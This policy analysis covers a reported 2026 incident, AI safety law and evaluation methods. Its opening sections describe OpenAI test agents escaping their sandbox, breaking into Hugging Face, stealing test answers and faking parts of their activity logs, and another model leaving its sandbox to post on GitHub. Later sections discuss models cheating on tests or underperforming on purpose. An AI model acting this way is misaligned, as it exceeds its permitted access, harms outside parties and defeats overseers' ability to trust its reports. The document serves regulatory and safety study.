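Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's own testing. About 700 agents took part, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

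The agents got into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and had to find and repair the damage. In the first days it was unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

After the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier case it had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence was poor evidence that nothing had happened to them, since no rule required them to disclose such incidents.

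In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". That was a fair description of the evidence at the time, and the rules that came out of the debate still reflect it.

### Was it a "critical safety incident"?

California, New York and Illinois have all built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Only California's law was in force in July 2026, but all three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and give the term the same four-category definition, so the breach is a test of the other two laws as well.

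| Category | What must have happened | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results | Nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk comes about: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below the bar |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
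| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Open to argument |

The first three categories all require serious harm, so the question depends on the deception category. Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three elements and find some doubt about each.

First, the model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they may have been using every means they had of solving the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, have since investigated. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts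 of their own activity logs, so the evidence for this first element is considerably stronger than it was in July.

The incident must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED took this to exempt the sort of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to bring out hacking skills on a set task in a closed environment and, as far as they know, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading is better, because under KQED's a developer could avoid reporting almost any accident in its laboratory by pointing out that a test was under way.

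The last element is the hardest to satisfy. The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", where a catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in AI raise the potential consequences of an agent's actions, and that a break-in with no injuries and limited costs is far from mass casualties. So although hundreds of agents with hacking skills and no human control are a worrying sign, a developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it didn't have to report the incident.

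They see a deeper fault in the design of these laws. Officials want incident reports to help them find out whether something was deceptive or points to a larger danger, but the developer has to answer those questions first and must report only if the answers are bad enough.

SB 53's drafters foresaw this type of event, and their definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. But they assumed that only an enormous attack would be worth reporting, and made no provision for a small early one that could serve as a warning.

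### Why the state received no mandatory report

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

"Threshold" is ambiguous in this field, and two explanations circulate. One is that the definition of an incident requires too much harm. The other is that the models fell below the 10^26 operations that legally make a model a frontier model. At a hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the act's "thresholds" when it passed. She may have meant compute or harm.

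The definition is the better explanation. The emergency office's later statement concerns which kinds of incident are reportable and does not mention how the models were trained. Arnold and Llerena base their doubts entirely on the definition. There is no good evidence for the compute explanation in this case, because OpenAI has not published a training total for either model. It is still possible, since even the deception category applies only to a "frontier model" and Anthropic has shown that a leading model can be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

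California's own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed in November. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), issued in September, refers to agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols, sometimes together. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the review, doesn't explain why the breach went unreported. Its proposals include wider incident reporting, which fits the first explanation, and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the compute threshold less important. The announcement therefore gives somewhat more support to the explanation based on the definition, but doesn't settle the matter.

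State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. This is plausible, because that bill's definition of a safety incident had no deception test and included a model acting by itself in ways no user had requested. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53. The bill's annual outside audits might have made more difference than its reporting rule.

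A mandatory report might not have given the state much information. Arnold and Llerena say that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Counting from July 16, the ordinary deadline would have been July 31. OpenAI published its account ten days before that, but the victim had already gone public. Disclosure can take longer when the victim does not go public, as with the German website, where about four months passed before reporters uncovered OpenAI's connection to it.

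### What governments can see inside a developer

SB 53 is an exception to the focus on release because it requires developers to give the state summaries of risk from internal use. Legislators recognized in 2025 that a model could be dangerous before its release. But the developer makes the assessment, the state gets only a summary, and the summaries normally arrive every three months. That may be enough to track risk that builds slowly, but it is a poor way to learn promptly that agents have attacked another company.

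The California Legislature also exempted these summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law. There are good reasons for this, since a report may describe a security flaw that hasn't been fixed. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but criticize some state laws for limiting how officials can share what they learn from internal-use assessments. A state emergency office has little expertise in frontier AI and no responsibility for national security, so a warning that stays there may never reach anyone able to act on it.

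Developers will usually have stronger models internally than the ones they sell, and may run the internal models with fewer safeguards, especially in tests. Arnold and Llerena expect this gap to widen as companies use AI to speed up their own research. If they are right, laws that apply only from release will cover a smaller share of the risk each year, even if nobody finds a loophole in them. The British committee lists the lack of controls on internal deployment and training as a separate gap from incident reporting.

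Outside investigators can fill some of this gap, but on the developer's terms. METR and Redwood Research examined 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report supplied the best evidence on deception, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

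### OpenAI's request to California

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had supported only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the act to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require monitoring for serious incidents in those stages. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the act. By then the company had begun rewriting its own safety rules.

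OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would be easier for investigators to check than the present wording, because they can usually establish whether an agent entered someone else's system without permission, but may argue for months about whether it was being deceptive. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify under OpenAI's definition.

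Other warnings would probably go unreported. On July 20, the day before it took responsibility for the breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That model apparently compromised nobody's confidential information, so under OpenAI's definition the state might never hear of a similar case. Yet an escape that harms nobody is still evidence of a weakness that could matter a great deal next time. Arnold and Llerena's definition would cover both incidents, because it includes events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as hacking and biology, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

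The request drew some suspicion. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider observed that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Calvin, who has followed the company's lobbying, mocked its account of its history with the bill but welcomed the proposal, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Self-interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to check the definition, which is narrower than it needs to be.

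### Whether to keep the exemptions

Research freedom is a good reason to keep some exemption for work before release. Most AI research is harmless, and a university group that had to file documents for each experiment would run fewer of them. Safety testing needs this freedom too, because a company can't learn how well a model hacks without letting it try, often with the filters off. If companies had to report every alarming result to the government, some would avoid looking for such results.

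To address that danger, Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't escape reporting by testing less, and letting companies report less serious findings anonymously and in aggregate. A rule could also apply only when an experiment's effects reach outsiders. OpenAI would then have needed no permission to run its hacking test, but it would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers in other fields already follow similar rules. For example, a biologist who is free to study a virus still has to report it if the virus gets out of the building.

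The usual argument for exempting small developers is cost. This is a reasonable objection to audits, published frameworks and regular risk assessments, which take staff that a small company may not have. It is a much weaker objection to incident reports, because a company only has to write one when its agents break into something, and the report can be short. SB 53 already makes this distinction by applying its incident rule to frontier developers of any size. The same reasoning would support extending the rule to capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, since exempting them saves developers very little and may leave many incidents unreported.

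Companies also want to know in advance what the law requires of them. This is the strongest argument for the EU's transition terms, at least for products that are no longer changing, but it doesn't support the states' definition of an incident. Two lawyers who went through that definition element by element could not say with confidence whether it covered the best-known AI incident of the year. A reporting rule triggered by unauthorized access to someone else's system would be wider and clearer.

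The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a response to this dilemma because the act produces evidence for later policy. On that view, a light law was a sensible start, and writing detailed rules for rogue agents in 2025, before anyone had seen one attack a company, would have been a mistake. But a law meant to gather evidence depends most on its reporting rule. California's rule did not require a report of the most informative incident of its first year, and most of what the state learned came from the victim, the developer and the press.

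## Safe harbors that fix a standard of care at one date

A safe harbor leaves a legal duty in place and names one way to meet it, whereas an exemption removes the duty. Laws often require something as vague as "reasonable care", and a company can't know how a court will interpret that after an accident. So a legislature names a practice, such as a technical standard or an outside audit, and promises some protection to anyone who follows it. The protection continues until somebody amends the practice or the law that refers to it, so in the meantime a company can meet every requirement of the safe harbor while taking less care than a sensible engineer would.

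### From immunity to a piece of evidence

Safe harbors vary widely in strength. The one in California's SB 813, a bill on private certification of AI models, went through three versions in about 18 months.

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 made certification an affirmative defense. A developer sued over an injury would win by proving that a state-designated private body had certified its model at the time of the injury, unless the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

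The committee's staff objected that certified developers would have little financial reason to keep looking for new risks, and that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent experts could revise standards more quickly. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already take a good certificate into account without a new defense.

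In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A court would presume that the developer took due care, but the injured person could rebut this with evidence, for instance that the certifier never tested for the ability that caused the harm. By January 2026 the presumption no longer appeared among the bill's provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

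Governor Newsom signed the act on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains a rule about evidence but no liability protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can therefore give an old audit little weight.

### What the AI laws name, and who can update it

The EU's AI Act borrows the "presumption of conformity" from European product law. Standards bodies write a technical standard at the European Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a system built to this harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only to those requirements, but a standard for risk management can cover the whole legal duty while leaving out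 a danger that nobody knew about when the standards body wrote it. National authorities can still order a company to deal with a serious risk from a high-risk system, even when the system complies with the act.

Harmonised standards take years to write, so the act allows developers of general-purpose models to demonstrate compliance through a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Developers that don't sign it have to demonstrate compliance some other way. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for encouraging reviews of the code, which is easier to change than the act.

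The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, bans a short list of mostly intentional wrongs, such as developing AI to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the company can't cure. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with "the most recent version" of the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It also has a defense if it discovers the violation through red-teaming or other testing, or through someone else's complaint, even if it doesn't follow NIST's profile.

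Because the Texas statute refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, legislators don't have to amend the law each time NIST revises it. But this keeps the standard current only if NIST keeps revising the profile, which it published in July 2024, before the first reasoning models. A company can also rely on "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework", and the statute doesn't clearly require the latest edition of that framework.

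Colorado's first AI act offered a similar benefit. It required companies to take reasonable care when they used AI for consequential decisions about people, and let them demonstrate that care with a risk program consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The replacement, which applies from January 1, 2027, removes the affirmative defenses, as the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains. It also removes the duty of reasonable care, so companies mostly no longer need those defenses.

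Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), compliance with the new act is no defense to breaking any other law. A lender that sends every required notice can still lose a discrimination case. Some narrower safe harbors remain. For example, insurers subject to the state's separate rules on insurance algorithms are treated as complying with the act in their insurance business. Companies also usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general sues, though this provision expires in 2030.

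| Law | Named practice | What following it earns | Who can update the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Harmonised standards | Presumption of conformity | European standards bodies; the Commission can withdraw its recognition |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Code of practice | A way to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists | The AI Office, working with developers and experts |
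| Texas | NIST's latest profile or another recognized framework, plus an internal review that finds the violation | A defense to liability | NIST or the other framework's publisher |
| Colorado, from 2027 | No general AI risk framework | No general defense | Not applicable |
| California SB 813 | An audit under a recognized standard | Evidence that a court may weigh | The state's Government Operations Agency |

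California's agency must review its criteria "regularly", whereas an earlier draft required a review at least once a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), legislators dropped the deadline so that officials would not be in "a constant state of review" as the number of standards grew. That concern is reasonable for a small staff, but without a deadline there is no set date after which a review is overdue.

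### The 18 identifiers in health records

A much older safe harbor gives a better idea of what happens over decades. The US Department of Health and Human Services published it in December 2000 as part of the privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 law on health insurance and health records. The department wrote it for the databases and public records of the time, not for AI.

*Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) describes the two ways HIPAA lets hospitals share records with researchers without exposing patients. An expert can certify that the risk of re-identification is minimal, or the hospital can use the method HIPAA calls Safe Harbor and remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and dates more exact than a year. After either method, HIPAA no longer regulates the data.

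The department chose a fixed list because few small clinics employed a statistician, and a list gave them steps to follow and certainty that they had complied. The main danger was that somebody would match health records against public records such as voter rolls, so clinics must remove the details needed for such a match. For example, they must remove addresses but can keep the first three digits of a postal code if more than 20,000 people live in the area sharing those digits.

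The list doesn't cover combinations of ordinary facts. Suppose a record keeps a three-digit postal area with 500,000 residents, the patient's sex, the patient's age in years, and a diagnosis that one person in a thousand has. If half the residents share the patient's sex, one in 80 shares the age, and these facts are independent, the expected number of matching people is:

500,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/1,000 ≈ 3

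Adding a drug that a third of these patients take leaves about one patient. The figures are invented, but Safe Harbor allows all of these details to stay. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* likewise notes that rare diagnoses, unusual patterns of procedures and specific drug regimens can help identify a patient even though they are not on the list.

Someone still has to identify that one person, which used to be slow work. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes two famous cases in which someone identified people by matching sparse traces in AOL's search logs and Netflix's film ratings against other data. Such attacks took expertise, custom programming and a lot of labor, which protected most people in most datasets. Language models can now pick out the revealing details, search the web for matching evidence and reason about whether two records describe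 the same person.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether AI agents could re-identify anonymous profiles without human help, and concluded that they can. The researchers collected online profiles whose owners' identities they knew and had a language model remove direct identifiers, such as personal web addresses and social media handles. They then gave each profile to an agent with web search, in a task meant to be difficult even for a motivated human. The profiles were easier targets than hospital records, however, because they still named institutions and people the owner knew, while Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove the names of relatives and employers.

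*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) describes an experiment closer to medicine. Researchers wrote prompts tailored to a particular institution, and a language model found protected health information (PHI) that automatic de-identification systems had missed. The reference answers that developers use to grade those systems had missed it too, so the systems' published accuracy was probably too high. The systems failed to apply the rule, which is a different problem from a gap in the rule itself, and a hospital can use the same prompts to clean its records before anyone else sees them.

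Doctors also reveal patient details to chatbots. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* concerns clinicians who leave out names and record numbers but add diagnoses, drugs and procedures one message at a time. A patient is "k-anonymous" when at least k people fit the description, and each added fact tends to lower k, as in the calculation above. In American Medical Association surveys cited in the study, 38% of physicians used AI in their practice in 2023 and 72% in 2026, though this includes administrative work. In a 2025 survey of 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries, only 29% thought their institution governed AI well.

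*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review of the field, finds the overall remaining risk to patients hard to quantify. The studies do show that the labor of matching records, which made removing the 18 listed identifiers safer than it looked, now protects patients less.

Under HIPAA, a hospital loses Safe Harbor if it has "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information, alone or combined with other information, to identify a patient. In guidance from 2012, the department gave the example of a record that lists a patient's occupation as former president of the state university. But it also said that knowing about published re-identification methods doesn't by itself count as actual knowledge. A hospital that knows about every study described here can therefore keep using the list. The department's reading avoids ending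 the safe harbor for everybody whenever someone publishes a good attack, but it also means that the actual-knowledge clause covers problems with individual records and not general improvements in re-identification tools.

The same list can be too strict. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) notes that three-digit postal codes are too coarse for many public health studies. Expert certification avoids both faults, because the expert can consider current tools and who will receive the data. According to *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Ontario's guidance similarly has data holders measure the risk and decide whether it is acceptably small. British institutions also keep de-identified text in secure computing environments, where it is harder to combine with outside data.

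### Safe harbors for people who test AI

Outside researchers need a different safe harbor, one that protects them from the companies whose models they test. Longpre and colleagues made the best-known proposal in March 2024, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Safety testers try to get around a model's safeguards, but companies' terms of service often prohibited this, and researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued.

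The proposal asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Several companies already protected people who reported ordinary security flaws, but those policies didn't clearly cover someone who persuaded a chatbot to give dangerous advice. Some companies also ran special access programs. Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute, because a company that chooses its own critics can exclude those it finds inconvenient.

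Agents make these promises harder to write. A developer can promise not to sue over tests of its own model, but it can't waive the claims of another company whose website the agent damages. If a researcher had reproduced the Hugging Face breach on the real site, OpenAI's permission would have been no defense against Hugging Face. A promise that covers only "model outputs" may not cover the software that lets an agent browse, run code and use passwords. Companies that want outsiders to test agents should name those activities in their terms and supply realistic copies of websites to attack.

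### Keeping the protection up to date

A safe harbor provides useful certainty. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* lists lower legal and reputational risk as an advantage of HIPAA's list, and without that list many hospitals would probably have shared less data. A small AI company that can't afford to argue about reasonable care in court would also benefit from a clear standard. But the people harmed when an outdated practice fails to protect them had no say in choosing it.

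An expiry date is the simplest way to limit that drawback. Under the original SB 813, a certifier's designation would have lapsed after three years. At the 3.6-month doubling time given earlier, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow roughly a thousandfold in that time. Three years is therefore far too long for a frontier model, though it might suit software that screens loan applications and rarely changes.

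The original bill also tied protection to technical change. Certifiers had to specify which updates to a model would require a new certificate, and the attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. These provisions addressed the right problem, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the bill didn't explain how the attorney general would monitor any of it. Revocation would also have come too late for anyone injured while the certificate was valid.

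Texas's reference to the current version of a standard requires less monitoring by the state, but it gives control to the standard's publisher, which can loosen the standard as well as tighten it. A new version can also put a careful company out of compliance immediately, so a law like this should include a grace period. SB 53's safe harbor for incident reports similarly depends on federal officials.

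Ending protection when a company learns of a new danger gives companies a reason not to look, even if it sounds fairer than a fixed date. The committee's staff raised this problem with the original SB 813, under which a business that examined a certified model too closely might create evidence of intentional misconduct. Texas addresses this well with a defense that rewards companies for discovering their own violations. HIPAA's clause could work better if the department announced when a common technique had defeated the list and gave hospitals a fixed time to respond. Each hospital would then know when its protection ended without having to judge the research itself.

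Weaker protection also adapts better as standards go out of date, because a rebuttable presumption loses force as evidence against the old practice accumulates, even if no official updates the standard. But weaker protection gives companies less reason to seek certification, and the trade group TechNet complained that the January 2026 version of SB 813 lacked "clear incentives". Audits under the final act are voluntary, and their only legal benefit is that they can serve as evidence in court. In November, the Governor of California released recommendations for mandatory outside verification throughout training, development and deployment. Requiring verification would solve the incentive problem without restoring immunity.

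## Dangerous-capability tests that models outgrow

An auditor who vouches for a frontier model relies on dangerous-capability evaluations for much of the evidence of what the model can do. These tests work well for showing that a weak model is harmless. As models improve, they get high scores, which are much harder to interpret.

### What a low score rules out

Testers can't responsibly have someone build a biological weapon to find out whether a model can help, so they use rule-out tests. These are easier tasks that anybody with the dangerous ability ought to manage, such as finding the errors in a laboratory protocol. A model that fails them probably can't help build a weapon, but one that passes may still lack the ability, because making a weapon takes many skills that the tests leave out.

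Failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure cuts the 10% to about 0.7%, while a pass raises it to about 35%, which justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that the model has the ability. Now suppose that models in general have improved, so that even one without the ability passes 95% of the time. The chance then stays at 10% whether the model passes or fails, so the test no longer helps testers judge whether it has the ability.

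A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several versions from different points in training, including some without safeguards, and used the highest score that any of them achieved. A score can also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the performance achieved with the standard one, according to Anthropic's system card (2026), its published report on the model's abilities and risks.

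### How much a question reveals

Test designers have a standard way to describe saturation. In the simplest version of item response theory, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The information that the answer gives about θ is proportional to P(1 − P), so it falls as the result becomes more predictable. When the model has an even chance of success, P(1 − P) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When the model succeeds 97% of the time, it is 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291, or about 8.6 times less.

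| Chance of success (P) | Information, P(1 − P) | Questions needed to match 100 at P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 156 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 278 |
| 0.97 | 0.0291 | 859 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the information, so it is about 2.9 times as wide at a score of 97% as at 50%. Suppose a tester's best guess is that a model will get half of a set of harder questions right. If the guess comes from 100 questions of that difficulty, the 95% range is roughly 40% to 60%. If it comes from a score of 97 on 100 easier questions, the range is roughly 24% to 76%.

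The formula is symmetrical, so a test that a model nearly always fails gives as little detail about its ability as one it nearly always passes. The lack of detail about a failing model does no harm in a rule-out test, because the tester only needs to know that the model is below some level. But once the model nearly always passes, the test shows only that it is above a level that no longer matters.

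### What Anthropic could still conclude in 2026

Hacking tests were the first to reach their ceiling. By February, Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's current cyber evaluations, and the company wrote that it could no longer use them to track progress. The model scored about 100% on one of them, Cybench, but Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts worked. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on 15% of single attempts would solve a task at least once in 30 attempts 99% of the time. The score is therefore compatible with quite low reliability, though even an unreliable model could help an attacker who can try 30 times.

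The replacements have worked better so far. Anthropic now tests whether models can attack real software, such as the Firefox browser. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5* reports that, with safeguards off, Claude Mythos produced a full working exploit on 70.8% of the Firefox targets and Opus 4.8 on 8.8%. Neither score is close to 100%, so the test could still measure improvement. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on Firefox and three other cyber tests, but Cybench is not among its main tests.

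Anthropic relied increasingly on judgment to rule out dangerous capabilities in biology. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessors on a range of biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made critical errors that left protocols unworkable. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the company's next threshold, though this was "less clear" than it would have liked, partly because the company lacked access to restricted information about likely attackers.

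In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not help create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, it judged that Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. The comparison was sensible, but it carried the uncertainty about Mythos 5 over to Opus 5. The September card added automated tests on designing RNA sequences and on predicting whether altered virus shells still work. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon.

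Staff opinion mattered most in assessing AI research ability. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, its threshold was the ability to fully do the job of a junior remote researcher at the company. The model's benchmark scores were roughly at the level where Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied on general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with the tools available then or soon, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, their unanimity would be compatible with about 17% of staff disagreeing. They knew the model well, which is a reason to take their answer seriously, but they also worked for the company selling it, which is a reason to want further evidence.

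By September, Anthropic was using a broader mix of evidence, including a newer benchmark, CoBench, internal measures of research speed, a list of the model's weaknesses compared with human researchers, and outside tests by METR. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers and engineers. Using several kinds of evidence is better than relying on a survey alone, but people still have to decide how much each piece counts.

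In a test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That is a fair reading, but the test can never lead to stronger protection if low scores count as reassurance and high scores count as inconclusive.

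A test meant to rule out a dangerous ability needs a rule for what to do when it can't, and the safest rule is to treat the model as if it had the ability. Anthropic did something close to this for AI research. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by more capable models, and to write those reports to the standard of the next threshold, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective judgment about whether a model had crossed that threshold. Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds since February 2026, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card.

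### METR's task suite reaches its limit

METR's time horizon comes from a logistic curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long each task takes a human expert. To place the upper end of that curve, METR needs tasks that the model fails. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's task suite in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

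Opus 4.6 solved more than 80% of the tasks and had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR therefore could not rule out with 95% confidence that the model would complete week-long tasks half the time. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. An early version of Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so each one had a very large effect on the estimate.

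In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported. Results from the two suites should be compared with some care, because equal multiples of task length don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends checking diagnostic plots alongside the headline figure, especially when testers add longer tasks.

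### A biology trial of mid-2025 models

An outcome trial measures what people achieve with a model's help, so it can remain useful after models reach top scores on written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on novices in dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Models were already beating experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether beginners could use that knowledge to carry out working experiments. Laboratory work requires manual skill and unwritten know-how, and a beginner may not know what to ask.

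The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 models. The help made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of tasks. It is hard to dismiss this finding as the product of a convenient analysis, because independent judges assessed the work and the researchers registered their statistical plan before they learned which results belonged to which group.

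A real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. If the groups were equal in size and 10% of unaided novices had succeeded, a trial of 153 people would have had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 27%. It would probably have missed a rise to 15%, which could matter a good deal if many people tried.

The result is still a good reason not to treat a high score on a written biology test as proof that a novice could make a weapon, because such tests ignore obstacles that people and laboratories add. Some of those obstacles remain as models improve, since a better chatbot doesn't improve anyone's manual dexterity. But the result is poor evidence that models of late 2026 give novices no useful help. Leading models can now finish much longer tasks than those of mid-2025, and they may also be better at noticing what a beginner has misunderstood.

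Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The trial tested older models on different tasks, so it doesn't contradict that judgment. A developer who wants to rely on the null result today would have to repeat the trial with a current model.

### Cheating and test awareness

If a model cheats without being caught, its score is too high, and testers can't conclude that it is at least as capable as the score suggests. If a model recognises a test and holds back, its score is too low. This undermines rule-out tests, which rely on a low score to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

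When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review detected many cases of cheating and helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about the model gave METR more confidence in the results. In its time-horizon tests, METR normally runs each task six times, flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, and has several people review them. The suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so wrongly counting one as solved can move a model's success rate on them from 40% to 60%.

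In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents cheated on a test by breaking in to find the answers. Any score they got with stolen answers would have overstated their skill at the assigned task. But the break-in was better evidence of their hacking ability than the score could have been, so testers who delete such runs as invalid may lose their most important result.

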